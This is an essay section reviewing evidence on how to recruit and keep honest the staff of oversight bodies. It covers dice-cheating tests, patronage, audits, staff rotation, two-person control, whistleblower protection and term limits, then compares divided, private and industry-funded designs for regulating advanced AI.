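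The dice tasks from India and Denmark differ in that they don't reveal their purpose by asking about honesty. In the Danish version, people report how many of 40 dice rolls they guessed correctly. Suppose an employer flags anyone who reports 13 or more. By a rough calculation, about 1% of honest people would reach that score by luck, compared with 18% of people who cheat on one roll in ten and 99% of those who cheat on four in ten.

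The test would be much less accurate if applicants knew that the score counted. A dishonest candidate could pass by reporting seven correct guesses, the average for honest people. Researchers saw candid cheating because they promised anonymity and paid for it. An employer would have to hide the test inside something ordinary, such as the expenses claim for the interview, and change it whenever word got out. Secretly testing applicants may be unlawful in some countries, and it is a poor way to begin a relationship based on trust.

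Cheating at dice is also too common to disqualify applicants on its own. Most of the Copenhagen students cheated at least sometimes, yet many went on to work in one of the world's least corrupt administrations. To find out whether the score predicts misconduct, an agency would have to test all its recruits when they join, keep the results from managers so that they could not act on them, and compare the scores with misconduct years later. The study of Indian nurses did not follow people in this way.

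### Examinations, patronage and lots

An appointment by *patronage* depends on a powerful person's favour. The economist Guo Xu studied such appointments in *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), using records of British colonial governors from 1854 to 1966. The secretary of state for the colonies chose the governors, and Xu identified those who shared the secretary's ancestry, aristocratic rank or elite education. These connected governors got better-paid posts, but they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. They were failing at the job London had set them, though the people of the colonies may not have minded the lower taxes.

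Governors often stayed in post when the secretary of state changed, so Xu could compare the same governor with and without a connection to the secretary. Patronage therefore did harm both by choosing the wrong officials and by giving sound ones less reason to work. Both gaps disappeared after Britain abolished patronage in the 1930s.

In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, Emanuele Colonnelli, Mounu Prem and Edoardo Teso (2020) compared supporters of Brazilian parties that narrowly won local elections with supporters of parties that narrowly lost. The winners' supporters were much more likely to get public jobs, and by favouring them, politicians hired less competent people.

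Patrons sometimes choose well. Xu and Hans-Joachim Voth also studied more than 5,800 Royal Navy officers between 1690 and 1849, and found that officers whom admirals promoted with the help of family ties performed better in battle, on average, than those without such ties. Admirals knew their relatives well, and a bad captain could lose them a battle. A politician who appoints a friendly inspector general, by contrast, may benefit if the friend does the job badly.

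Examinations limit that kind of favouritism, though politicians can work around them. Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez found that after the United States introduced civil service exams in 1883, customs offices hired people with better professional backgrounds and kept them longer, but did not collect revenue more cheaply. Managers had shifted hiring towards posts the exams did not cover. Exams also test knowledge rather than honesty, as Hanna and Wang showed with their model of Indian recruitment.

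When offices are filled by lot, nobody chooses who gets them. Classical Athens filled most of its public offices this way, along with the council of 500 that prepared the assembly's business. Volunteers entered the draw, and the winners had to pass a public scrutiny of their citizenship and conduct before taking office. They normally served for one year, faced an audit at the end, and never held the same office again. The Athenians made an exception where skill mattered most, and elected their generals.

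Venice mixed lots with votes. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, it chose its head of state, the doge, in this way:

1. Thirty members of the Great Council, drawn by lot, were reduced by another lot to nine.
2. The nine elected forty, whom a lot reduced to twelve.
3. The twelve elected twenty-five, whom a lot reduced to nine.
4. The nine elected forty-five, whom a lot reduced to eleven.
5. The eleven elected forty-one, who elected the doge.

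Venice elected its doge by alternating lotteries and votes, so nobody could know in advance whom to bribe. The computer scientists Miranda Mowbray and Dieter Gollmann found that this procedure gave minorities some chance while still favouring popular candidates.

Choosing leaders by lot may also affect how they behave. *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh, Katja Rost and Thomas Ehrmann, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment that chose some leaders by competition, some by lot, and some by lot from among the best performers. Very overconfident people who had won by competition alone were more willing to use their position for their own benefit than equally overconfident people chosen by the partly random method. A leader who knows that luck played a part may feel less entitled to the rewards. But Bendahan and colleagues' Swiss leaders were all given power by lottery,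 and many still enriched themselves at their followers' expense.

Choosing an oversight body's staff by lottery from qualified candidates would mainly reduce the advantage of people who are good at getting promoted. In the earlier example of malevolent staff who advance twice as easily as their colleagues, replacing two of the five promotions with lotteries among all eligible staff would reduce their final share of posts from 24% to about 7.5%. A lottery among a shortlist would achieve less, because manipulators would be better at getting on the list, and a minister who writes the list could fill it with loyalists. A lottery would also sometimes pass over the best candidate, which matters little among eight good inspectors but a great deal if only one applicant understands the technology.

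### Pay and the job advertisement

An employer can also change who applies by changing the wage. In 2011, when the Mexican government was hiring community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi arranged for it to advertise 3,750 pesos a month at some recruitment sites and 5,000 at others, chosen at random. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), they report that the higher wage attracted applicants who had higher IQ scores and better-paid previous jobs, and who were at least as committed to public service as those at the lower-wage sites. People offered a job at the higher wage were also more likely to accept it.

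In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee (2020) describe how Zambia recruited its first community health assistants with posters that stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. The career posters drew applicants who were less public-spirited on average. But the most able of them were just as public-spirited as the most able applicants in the other districts, and the selection panels hired the most able. Recruits from the career-poster districts visited 29% more households than the other recruits, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25%. All the recruits had the same job on the same terms, including pay, so the difference came from who had applied.

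Erika Deserranno's experiment in Uganda found the opposite. When a charity's advertisements for a new health job suggested higher earnings, people assumed the work did less for the community, and the most public-spirited were less likely to apply. The most public-spirited recruits also stayed longest and performed best.

Hanna and Wang's inequality can accommodate most of these results, though they seem to conflict with the Danish finding that higher public pay draws less honest applicants. For the strong candidate who could earn 30 privately, raising the public wage from 20 to 26 lowers what the job's other attractions must be worth from 10 to 4, so the new applicants care less about those attractions than the existing ones do. Higher pay therefore brings in more honest people if the attraction was bribes, but people who care less about serving if it was public service. Denmark is plainly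 closer to the second case. The model does not explain why better-paid Mexican applicants were no less committed, unless able people there also tended to be more public-spirited.

The Danish experiment measured cheating, the Mexican one assessed character largely by questionnaire, and the Zambian one counted visits and healthy children. A health worker who wants promotion has to visit households, because managers can count the visits. In a secret agency or a small inspectorate, an ambitious officer may advance faster by pleasing superiors than by finding violations, and nobody counts the violations an inspector overlooks.

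## Which rules keep officials honest in post?

Careful hiring lowers only the unsuitable share of recruits, one of the four rates in the staffing model. Rules for serving staff affect the other three. They can lower *c* (the rate at which sound staff become unsuitable), lower *s* (the rate at which sound staff leave) or raise *d* (the rate at which unsuitable staff leave).

### Random audits

Brazil has run one of the largest tests of auditing. Its mayors spend federal money on schools, clinics and sanitation with little supervision. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office began using public draws, held alongside the national lottery, to choose which municipalities to audit. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in each place, checking the accounts and whether the schools and clinics listed on invoices existed. The auditors could not choose which projects to examine. The office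 published their reports and sent them to prosecutors.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities facing their first audit with municipalities that the lottery had picked before. Corruption was 8% lower in those audited before. This understates the effect of the whole programme, because it excludes the reduction caused by the threat of an audit, which mayors faced even before their first one. An audit also reduced corruption by 7.5% in neighbouring municipalities that had local media to report it.

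Avis and colleagues estimate that 72% of the fall in corruption came from mayors' fear of legal consequences, and very little from voters replacing bad mayors with better ones. In the staffing model's terms, the audits mostly lowered *c*. They had no detectable effect on mismanagement, so there is little reason to expect audits to make an incompetent inspectorate competent. Surprise seems to matter too. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits, reports released just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily.

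Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a much stronger intervention on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points, or about a third. He measured missing spending as the gap between each road's official cost and an independent engineers' estimate. The audits worked even though the auditing agency was itself often considered corrupt, according to *Controlling Corruption*, a summary of the experiment. In the staffing model, a rule that cut *c* by a third would lower the long-run share of unsuitable staff from 13.6% to 11%.

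Audits can also shift corruption into other forms or weaken other checks. In the audited villages, project officials gave more of the paid work to their own relatives, which the engineers were not measuring. Olken had found that inviting villagers to monitor the projects made little difference on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed his data in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that the invitations worked well in villages without an audit but had no effect in audited ones, presumably because villagers there left the monitoring to the auditors. Staff of an oversight body with a respected auditor might likewise stop reporting misconduct they see.

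An engineer can estimate what a road should have cost, but checking whether an inspector was right to pass a reactor requires a second inspection by someone equally expert. An oversight body could recheck a random sample of its decisions this way. It would have to tell its staff about the checks, because much of the deterrence seems to come from expecting exposure. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, which the paper attributes to people's belief that the monitor would expose them.

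### Staff rotation

A bribed official and the person paying the bribe cannot enforce their deal in court, so they have to trust each other. Moving officials around regularly should make that trust harder to build. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea on students in Bonn, shortly after the German government ordered rotation in sensitive posts. In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could send a player acting as an official up to nine units of money, which tripled in the transfer. The official could then make an honest decision or one that helped the firm and cost each of the 16 other players three units. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything.

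When the same two people played together throughout, officials made the harmful decision in 43.3% of rounds. When the computer formed new pairs every round, they made it in 14.3%, and the average bribe fell by 44%. Later experiments broadly agree, but differ on whose behaviour changes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that firms offered bribes as often under rotation, but officials accepted fewer. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries repaid bribes less often when they faced strangers, and German firms also offered less.

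Rotation therefore lowers *c* for bribery and capture, which require an outside partner, but not for abuses an official can commit alone, such as an analyst reading a former girlfriend's messages.

Abbink notes that his experiment leaves out the drawbacks of rotation, which include training, higher salaries for more versatile staff, and the loss of officials who know their subject. Japan lost such expertise when it rotated officials between regulating nuclear power and promoting it. Rotation within a narrower field reduces these drawbacks. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors full-time at each plant but moves them after seven years at most, so they leave the friends they made there but can still use their knowledge of reactors. An industry with three or four firms offers less room for this. An inspector who changed company every two years would return to the first within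 six to eight years, and both the inspector and the firms would expect it.

The assignment of work to officials can also be manipulated. At Madagascar's main port, the rules assigned import declarations to customs inspectors at random. The World Bank reports that from 2015 to 2017, 10% of the declarations on which tax was due went to inspectors in breach of those rules. These inspectors cleared them faster and judged them fraudulent less often. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) estimates the lost tax revenue at about 3% of all taxes collected. When an outside organisation took over the assignments, a new form of manipulation appeared.

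### Two-person control

The American military does not allow one person to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA announced a similar rule for its system administrators. Two-person control limits what one dishonest person can do, even if it makes nobody more honest.

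The value of pairing officers depends on how the pairs form. If 5% of staff are unsuitable and pairs are random, both partners are unsuitable in 0.25% of pairs. If staff choose their partners and the unsuitable ones choose each other, the figure can approach 5%. A team of twenty officers has a 64% chance of containing at least one unsuitable officer, but if they work in ten random pairs, the chance that both partners in any pair are unsuitable is about 2.5%. If the officers choose their partners, that chance can reach 26%, which is the chance that the team contains at least two unsuitable officers.

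This arithmetic depends on an honest partner objecting and holding firm. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested that assumption on 192 participants in Munich with a bribery game similar to Abbink's. Some officials decided alone. Others decided in pairs, and if they still disagreed after a minute of online chat, the honest option won, so either official could block a corrupt deal. Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% with two. When the two officials had to split the bribe, the figure was still 42%.

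If the partners had decided independently, the rate would have been about 6%. But the official who wanted the deal usually persuaded the other one. When the two disagreed at first, the deal went through in 73% of cases, or 53% when they split the bribe. Most of their messages were about how to keep the money coming, and few mentioned the harm to other people.

The result is less damning than it looks, because many of the single officials were not honest either. A deal also failed if the official took the bribe and did nothing in return, so pairs may simply have kept their side of the deal more often. Schickora also kept the same people together for all ten rounds and gave them no way to report each other. A later German experiment added the second person to the briber's side instead. This made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

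An honest partner who benefits from a colleague's fraud may break no rules and still never object. *Ethical Free Riding* (Gross, Leib and colleagues, 2018), a Dutch study, put 372 people in pairs. Each partner in turn saw a die roll on a screen and reported it, and both earned money if their reports matched. Some participants could change partners after every three rounds. Liars left honest partners and stayed with other liars, and pairs of liars asked to split up only 3.5% of the time. Many honest people also stayed with liars. Honest first players asked for a new partner 46% of the time when the second player had matched none of their three reports, but only 11% of the time when the second player had implausibly matched all three.

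Forcing everyone to change partners reduced the share of lies that earned the maximum from 31–38% to 9%. It did not significantly reduce the total gained by lying, because fewer pairs were honest than when people chose their partners freely. So breaking up partnerships makes it harder for the best-organised cheats to operate, but it does not make people honest.

*Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* (Gross and De Dreu, 2020) offers more encouraging evidence on random pairing. Participants were first asked to put balls in the less profitable of two buckets, simply because that was the rule. They then played a similar dice game in pairs, in which honest players would match 17% of the time. Two rule-breakers reported a match in 58% of rounds, two rule-followers in 37%, and mixed pairs in 42%, so one rule-follower limited cheating nearly as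 well as two. However, people who obey a pointless rule when nobody is watching may also obey bad orders.

In *Collaborative dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) found that people cheat together more in the laboratory than in the field, so pairs outside the laboratory may cheat less than these experiments suggest. People also cheat together more when the stakes are high and when no third party suffers. Staff of a secret agency never meet the people they harm, which may also make them more likely to cheat together.

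### Logged access

A surveillance body can record every search its staff make and require a reason for each one. This should lower *c*, because people expect exposure, and raise *d*, because the record helps to prove misconduct. Hospitals also have staff who look up people they know. In a trial that the accounting researcher John Jiang and colleagues published in 2022, software flagged 444 employees of a large American hospital who had opened patients' records without authorisation. About half of them received an email warning that night. Only 2% of those warned did it again, compared with 40% of the rest, which suggests that a warning can deter repeat offences without dismissals.

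The speed of the reply may be the important factor, because recordings that nobody looks at seem to change little. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock compared more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, D.C., some of whom were randomly assigned body cameras, and found that the cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints.

Reviewers usually have time to check only a sample of searches. If they check a random 2%, they have a 2% chance of seeing a single improper search, but a 64% chance of seeing at least one if there are fifty. Sampling is therefore much better at catching habitual misuse than one-off lapses. Reviewers may also see an improper search without recognising it, because the phone number of an employee's girlfriend looks like any other. They could compare searches with the staff's own contacts, but then the body would have to monitor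 its employees' private lives.

The reviewer should not be a colleague of the person under review or report to the same manager. At the FBI, lawyers from the Justice Department found most of the improper searches about Americans, but they could not check searches made with a filter that left no log.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars officials, for a year or two after they leave office, from working for the firms they oversaw or lobbying their old agency. This gives firms less reason to reward leniency and officials less reason to offer it. But officials can adjust to the rule. Some American officials, for example, kept their pay below the level at which a lobbying ban applied.

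The bans also affect who takes the job. The economists Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared commissioners who regulate electricity and other utilities in American states with and without such restrictions. Commissioners in states with restrictions were less likely to move to the private sector afterwards, as intended, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States that adopt these laws may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with bans deterring specialists who plan to return to the industry.

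Paying people while they wait should reduce that cost. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, gives staff part of their old salary if its rules stop them from taking a job they have found. This need not be expensive. If a body of 100 people loses five a year to industry and pays each of them 80% of salary for a year, it spends about 4% of its payroll. But the payments don't keep people's skills current. A reactor engineer can miss a year without much harm, while someone who tests AI models may find that the field has moved on.

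A ban may also keep staff in post longer. If it halved *c* but also halved the rates at which sound and unsuitable staff leave, the long-run unsuitable share would stay at 13.6%. The benefit depends on staff resisting temptation and still leaving at about the usual rate.

### Whistleblower protection

Someone who discovers an abuse can report it, keep quiet or resign. Protecting those who report should raise *d*, because managers learn about offenders sooner. It should also lower *s*, because sound staff can keep a clear conscience without resigning.

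Staff see wrongdoing that official checkers miss. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being dismissed, having to resign or losing responsibilities, though people whose cases reach the newspapers may have fared worse than most. Rewards seem to encourage reporting. In health care, where the law gives whistleblowers a share of the money that the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere.

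Secret agencies offer no such rewards, and their staff cannot safely go to a newspaper. America's general whistleblower law does not cover the intelligence agencies. A 1998 law lets their staff take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, and a presidential directive has forbidden retaliation since 2012, but the agencies themselves investigate most complaints of retaliation. In 2018 The Daily Beast reported on an official review of 190 such complaints at six agencies. Only one had ended in the whistleblower's favour, after 742 days. Some of the others must have been unfounded, but that record probably discourages staff from coming forward.

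Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, reported concerns about waste and illegal surveillance through the approved channels, and later talked to a reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the following year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but by then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple shop, and his treatment gave colleagues good reason to keep quiet.

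### Term limits

If sound staff become unsuitable at a steady rate, an agency can reduce the damage by limiting how long anyone stays. In the staffing model's base case, a ten-year limit on service would cut the long-run share of unsuitable staff from 13.6% to about 9%. The average member of staff would then have about four years' experience instead of ten, and the agency would have to hire 16% of its staff each year instead of 10%.

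The strongest evidence that time in office does harm comes from Italy. Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci compared towns where the mayor narrowly won re-election with towns where the mayor narrowly lost. Towns that kept their mayor got worse terms on public contracts, which suggests that mayors and local firms gradually learn to collude.

Officials in their last term pose a different danger, because they no longer need anyone's approval. Avis and colleagues cite earlier work in Brazil showing that mayors who cannot stand again are much more corrupt than those who can. They also cite a study of American governors that weighed the harm of entrenchment against the loss of discipline and found that term limits left voters 6% worse off.

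These are elected politicians, and the comparison changes for an appointed inspector. Hoping for another term makes a mayor behave well because voters decide whether to grant it, but it may make the head of an inspectorate obey whichever government makes that decision. A single long term removes that pressure. The head will still need a job afterwards, so a term limit works better alongside a cooling-off period.

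### When the head is the problem

Nearly all the good evidence concerns people monitored by a higher authority. Brazil's auditors worked for the federal government, not the mayors, and the hospital employees did not control the software that caught them. These studies don't show what happens when the person at the top wants the rule to fail.

Even a well-meaning head may be slow to check. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) let leaders decide whether to verify their subordinates' reports, which the subordinates could falsify for money. People saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and invested more money with them in a later game. The bonus appeared only when the cheating did not come at the leader's expense. A head who wants to be popular therefore has a reason to leave the logs unread. A corrupt head has many more options:

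| Rule | Main effect in the staffing model | How a corrupt head can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Lower *c* | Choose the auditors, or bury their reports |
| Rotation | Lower *c* | Transfer awkward staff and leave allies in place |
| Two-person control | None needed; limits what one person can do | Pick both partners |
| Access logs | Lower *c*, higher *d* | Authorise the misuse, so that the log looks clean |
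| Cooling-off period | Lower *c*, perhaps higher *a* (the unsuitable share of recruits) | Grant waivers to friends |
| Whistleblower protection | Higher *d*, lower *s* | See the complaint first and punish its author |
| Term limits | Higher *s* and *d* | Obtain an extension |

One weakness of the American channel for intelligence whistleblowers is that it relies on the head of the agency, who receives credible complaints from the inspector general and must pass them to Congress within seven days. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, did not forward it in time. The complaint came out because Atkinson risked his job by telling Congress that it existed. The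 administration released it after a public dispute, and Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

Audits and logs check whether staff follow the rules, so they can fail when the head writes the rules or approves an abuse in advance, as Hoover's headquarters did.

A term limit avoids this difficulty because nobody has to prove wrongdoing. But only one FBI director, Robert Mueller, has reached the ten-year limit that Congress set after Hoover, and in 2011 Congress passed a law that let him stay two more years.

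## Is it safer to divide or automate oversight?

Most rules that keep staff honest fail when the head of the oversight body wants them to. Some designers would therefore limit how much any one head controls, either by dividing oversight among several bodies or by giving part of the work to software.

### One body or several

Concentrated oversight has advantages. With a single jurisdiction, nobody can hide a dangerous project in the gap between two. A single body can also employ all the scarce experts. If a country has 60 people who can test advanced AI models, four bodies would get 15 each. And companies cannot choose a more lenient regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, changed its legal form and so moved to a smaller federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Senate investigators later found that fees from one bank, Washington Mutual, had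 made up 12–15% of that office's revenue. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress voted to abolish the office two years later.

But a single body is also a single point of failure, as Bostrom acknowledged, and someone who wants to exploit power would try harder to win a post that controls all of it than one that controls a tenth. A single body would also have no peers to press it to act, as foreign regulators pressed the FAA over the 737 MAX.

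Dividing oversight between regulators can make it safer if a company needs approval from all of them, but less safe if it needs approval from only one. Suppose each of two regulators has a 10% chance of siding with the industry, independently of the other. If a company needs both approvals, a dangerous product gets through 1% of the time. If the company can choose which regulator to ask, and knows which is lenient, the figure is 19%, compared with 10% for a single regulator. Requiring both approvals also blocks more safe products. If each regulator independently refuses 10% of them by mistake, 19% will be refused by at least one. Both regulators may also be more likely to side with the industry at the same time if they recruit from the same few companies.

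Surveillance is different because a second agency with its own copy of everyone's messages adds more people who could misuse them. Dividing surveillance makes people safer from snooping only if neither agency can read the messages alone.

### Banks with two sets of examiners

Under a 1994 law, many American banks are examined every 12 or 18 months, alternately by the state that chartered them and by a federal agency. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Because the schedule determines who examines a bank next, its condition should be the same, on average, whoever is examining it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how strictly state and federal examiners applied identical rules. An early version of the study covered banks with under $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State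 Regulators Too Lax?*

Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly undid this by raising ratings more often. The gap was largest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. After federal visits, banks admitted to more bad loans and held more capital. Some tidied up their accounts before a federal visit, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than measured.

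Leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were most lenient relative to federal examiners had more bank failures and more banks that could not repay government rescue money. This is weaker evidence than the rotation, because a bad local economy could both make examiners lenient and cause banks to fail. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) avoids much of that problem by looking at which banks happened to be due a federal examination early in the 2008 financial crisis.

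Stricter supervision then made a bank about three percentage points more likely to fail, against an average failure rate of 3.4%. It also brought failures forward by more than a year and reduced the cost to the deposit insurance fund by about nine cents per dollar of the bank's assets. The evidence on cost is weak, because it comes from only 116 failed banks and is of borderline significance. Supervisors usually decide when to close a bank, and strict ones did so sooner, so the higher failure rate does not mean that they ruined sound banks. But strictness also cut lending growth by about six percentage points, which hurts borrowers in a crisis.

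Agarwal and colleagues found that the state examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high and where the examiners lacked money and trained staff. An early version of the study also attributed this leniency to regulatory capture, but the 2013 version reports no support for corruption or the revolving door as an explanation. The state examiners seem to have been honest officials worried about jobs in their own state, so better vetting would not have made them stricter.

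Before the 1994 law took effect, state and federal examiners supervised the same banks in the same period, which was significantly stricter than taking turns. So the number of regulators mattered less than how they shared the work. Alternation gave the more lenient regulator a regular chance to reverse the stricter one's decisions. Banks also seem to have noticed which states were more lenient, since a state's leniency was related to banks' decisions to enter or move there.

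An international body that took turns with national inspectors could have similar trouble, because national inspectors would care about local jobs. The comparison is imperfect, since both sets of bank examiners followed the same published rules and a bank failure eventually becomes public. A body that prevents rare catastrophes might never learn that half of its inspections were too soft.

### Why dividing information can prevent deals

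Theory favours division more clearly when officials are willing to take bribes. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled regulators who would all offer to hide what they discovered about a company in return for a bribe, if it was profitable. To prevent this, the government has to make reporting the information at least as profitable.

Dividing information between inspectors can make bribery cheaper to prevent. Suppose a reactor has two faults. Hiding both is worth 100 to the owner, but hiding only one is worth 20, because the reactor will have to close for repairs anyway. One inspector who knows about both faults can demand a bribe of up to 100. If two inspectors know about one fault each, and neither knows whether the other will report, an inspector who wants to be certain of a deal can demand only 20. The government can then keep them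 both honest for 40 in total.

The result depends on the inspectors making only offers that the company would accept whatever its circumstances, as Laffont and Martimort assumed. An inspector who was willing to risk a refusal could ask for 80. The result also depends on the inspectors not sharing information, since two who cooperate are equivalent to one who knows everything. In Schickora's bribery game, officials who could chat usually talked their partners into the corrupt deal. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found in a related model that two regulators reduced the profit a company could make from its private information but also reduced economic efficiency.

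Dividing information among officials works best when they must make a deal to misbehave. It would have achieved little with the state bank examiners, because nobody had to bribe them.

### Separate agencies under one president

The simplest way to divide oversight is to have one agency promote a technology and another regulate it, as Congress did when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. But the president chooses the heads of both successor agencies, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* can probably dismiss them all. A president who wants reactors built quickly can pressure the safety regulator as easily as the promoter. The split does give safety officials a clear legal duty, which helps most when the president is paying little attention to their agency.

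The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but the fees are compulsory, which limits the industry's hold over the agency's money. A reactor owner cannot withhold the fees or move its reactor to another regulator, as Countrywide did with its mortgages.

### Public interest groups at the table

Another way to divide power is to give some of it to outsiders. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed *tripartism*, in which a public interest group becomes a third party alongside the regulator and the company. The law would give the group

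- all the information that the regulator has,
- a seat at the negotiations between the regulator and the company, and
- the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

Someone who had seen the same evidence could then challenge a lenient deal in court. In the reactor example, the owner would have to buy the group's silence as well as the inspector's. Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to try to win over the group too, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applies a related idea to price regulation. In its model, public hearings let advocacy groups challenge a regulator who may identify with the industry, and the best pricing rule depends partly on how effective these groups are.

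Tripartism does well on independence. The group hires its own staff, its members and donors pay them, and neither the regulator nor the company can dismiss them. But a donor may have interests of its own, and a group that opposes a technology outright could use its right to sue to obstruct safe projects. Secrecy is a harder problem, because giving the group everything a regulator knows about making a pathogen would create another place from which that knowledge could leak. The government could clear a few of the group's staff to see secrets, but it would then decide which critics get access, and it could withdraw their clearance.

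### Overseers that companies pay

Private bodies could also do the inspecting. Dean Ball proposed such a system for advanced AI before he became a White House adviser. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a version in which the government would license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and nobody yet knows which approach works best, so there is a case for trying several.

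Competition also gives overseers a reason to please the companies, which could move to another overseer. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the history of bank supervision suggests that they would have to be strong. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what might work. Factories there had chosen and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The same auditing firms worked in both groups, so the change came from who chose, paid and checked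 them.

### A FINRA for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single industry-funded body instead. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would decide which models count as advanced and test them for dangers such as hacking ability and deception. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

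Money from industry would let the body pay salaries that the US AI testing centre cannot afford. Hassabis wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, but does not say who would appoint or remove them. FINRA has more detailed rules. Public members must outnumber industry members on its board, and the board itself appoints the public members. Congress gave FINRA a legal basis, and the SEC must approve its rules, as the law professor Andrew Tuch explains in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026). The SEC can remove a FINRA board member who wilfully abuses the position, but only after a hearing, much as the tribunal in the Bustani case wanted for heads of international bodies. Even so, Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had been vice-chairman of FINRA's predecessor.

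Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, see some of the same dangers in an AI version. They compare companies that fund their own testers to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. Public members can also acquire conflicts of interest over time, so a majority of them does not guarantee independence. And a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies. They would separate the work, with money from outside the industry paying for writing the safety standards, companies paying for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions running the tests. Companies would also make a single commitment of money and model access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Without it, if three companies paid equal shares, any one could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget.

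Other proposals would give the power to different bodies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model from its first day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an American-led international forum like the IAEA. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the legal scholar Gadinis prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. In *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), Steele accepts a narrow role for industry bodies but thinks they cannot replace public oversight.

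So far the companies have moved faster than the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that after a draft executive order for a federally supervised body stalled inside the administration, the three companies planned one without government oversight, to open by early 2027. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the original reporting, lists people the companies' working group had discussed for senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, the former White House adviser, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet contacted some of the people listed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the leading companies a "cartel" (Taha, *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*). Rivals have reason to worry,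 because the body would help decide which models need testing.

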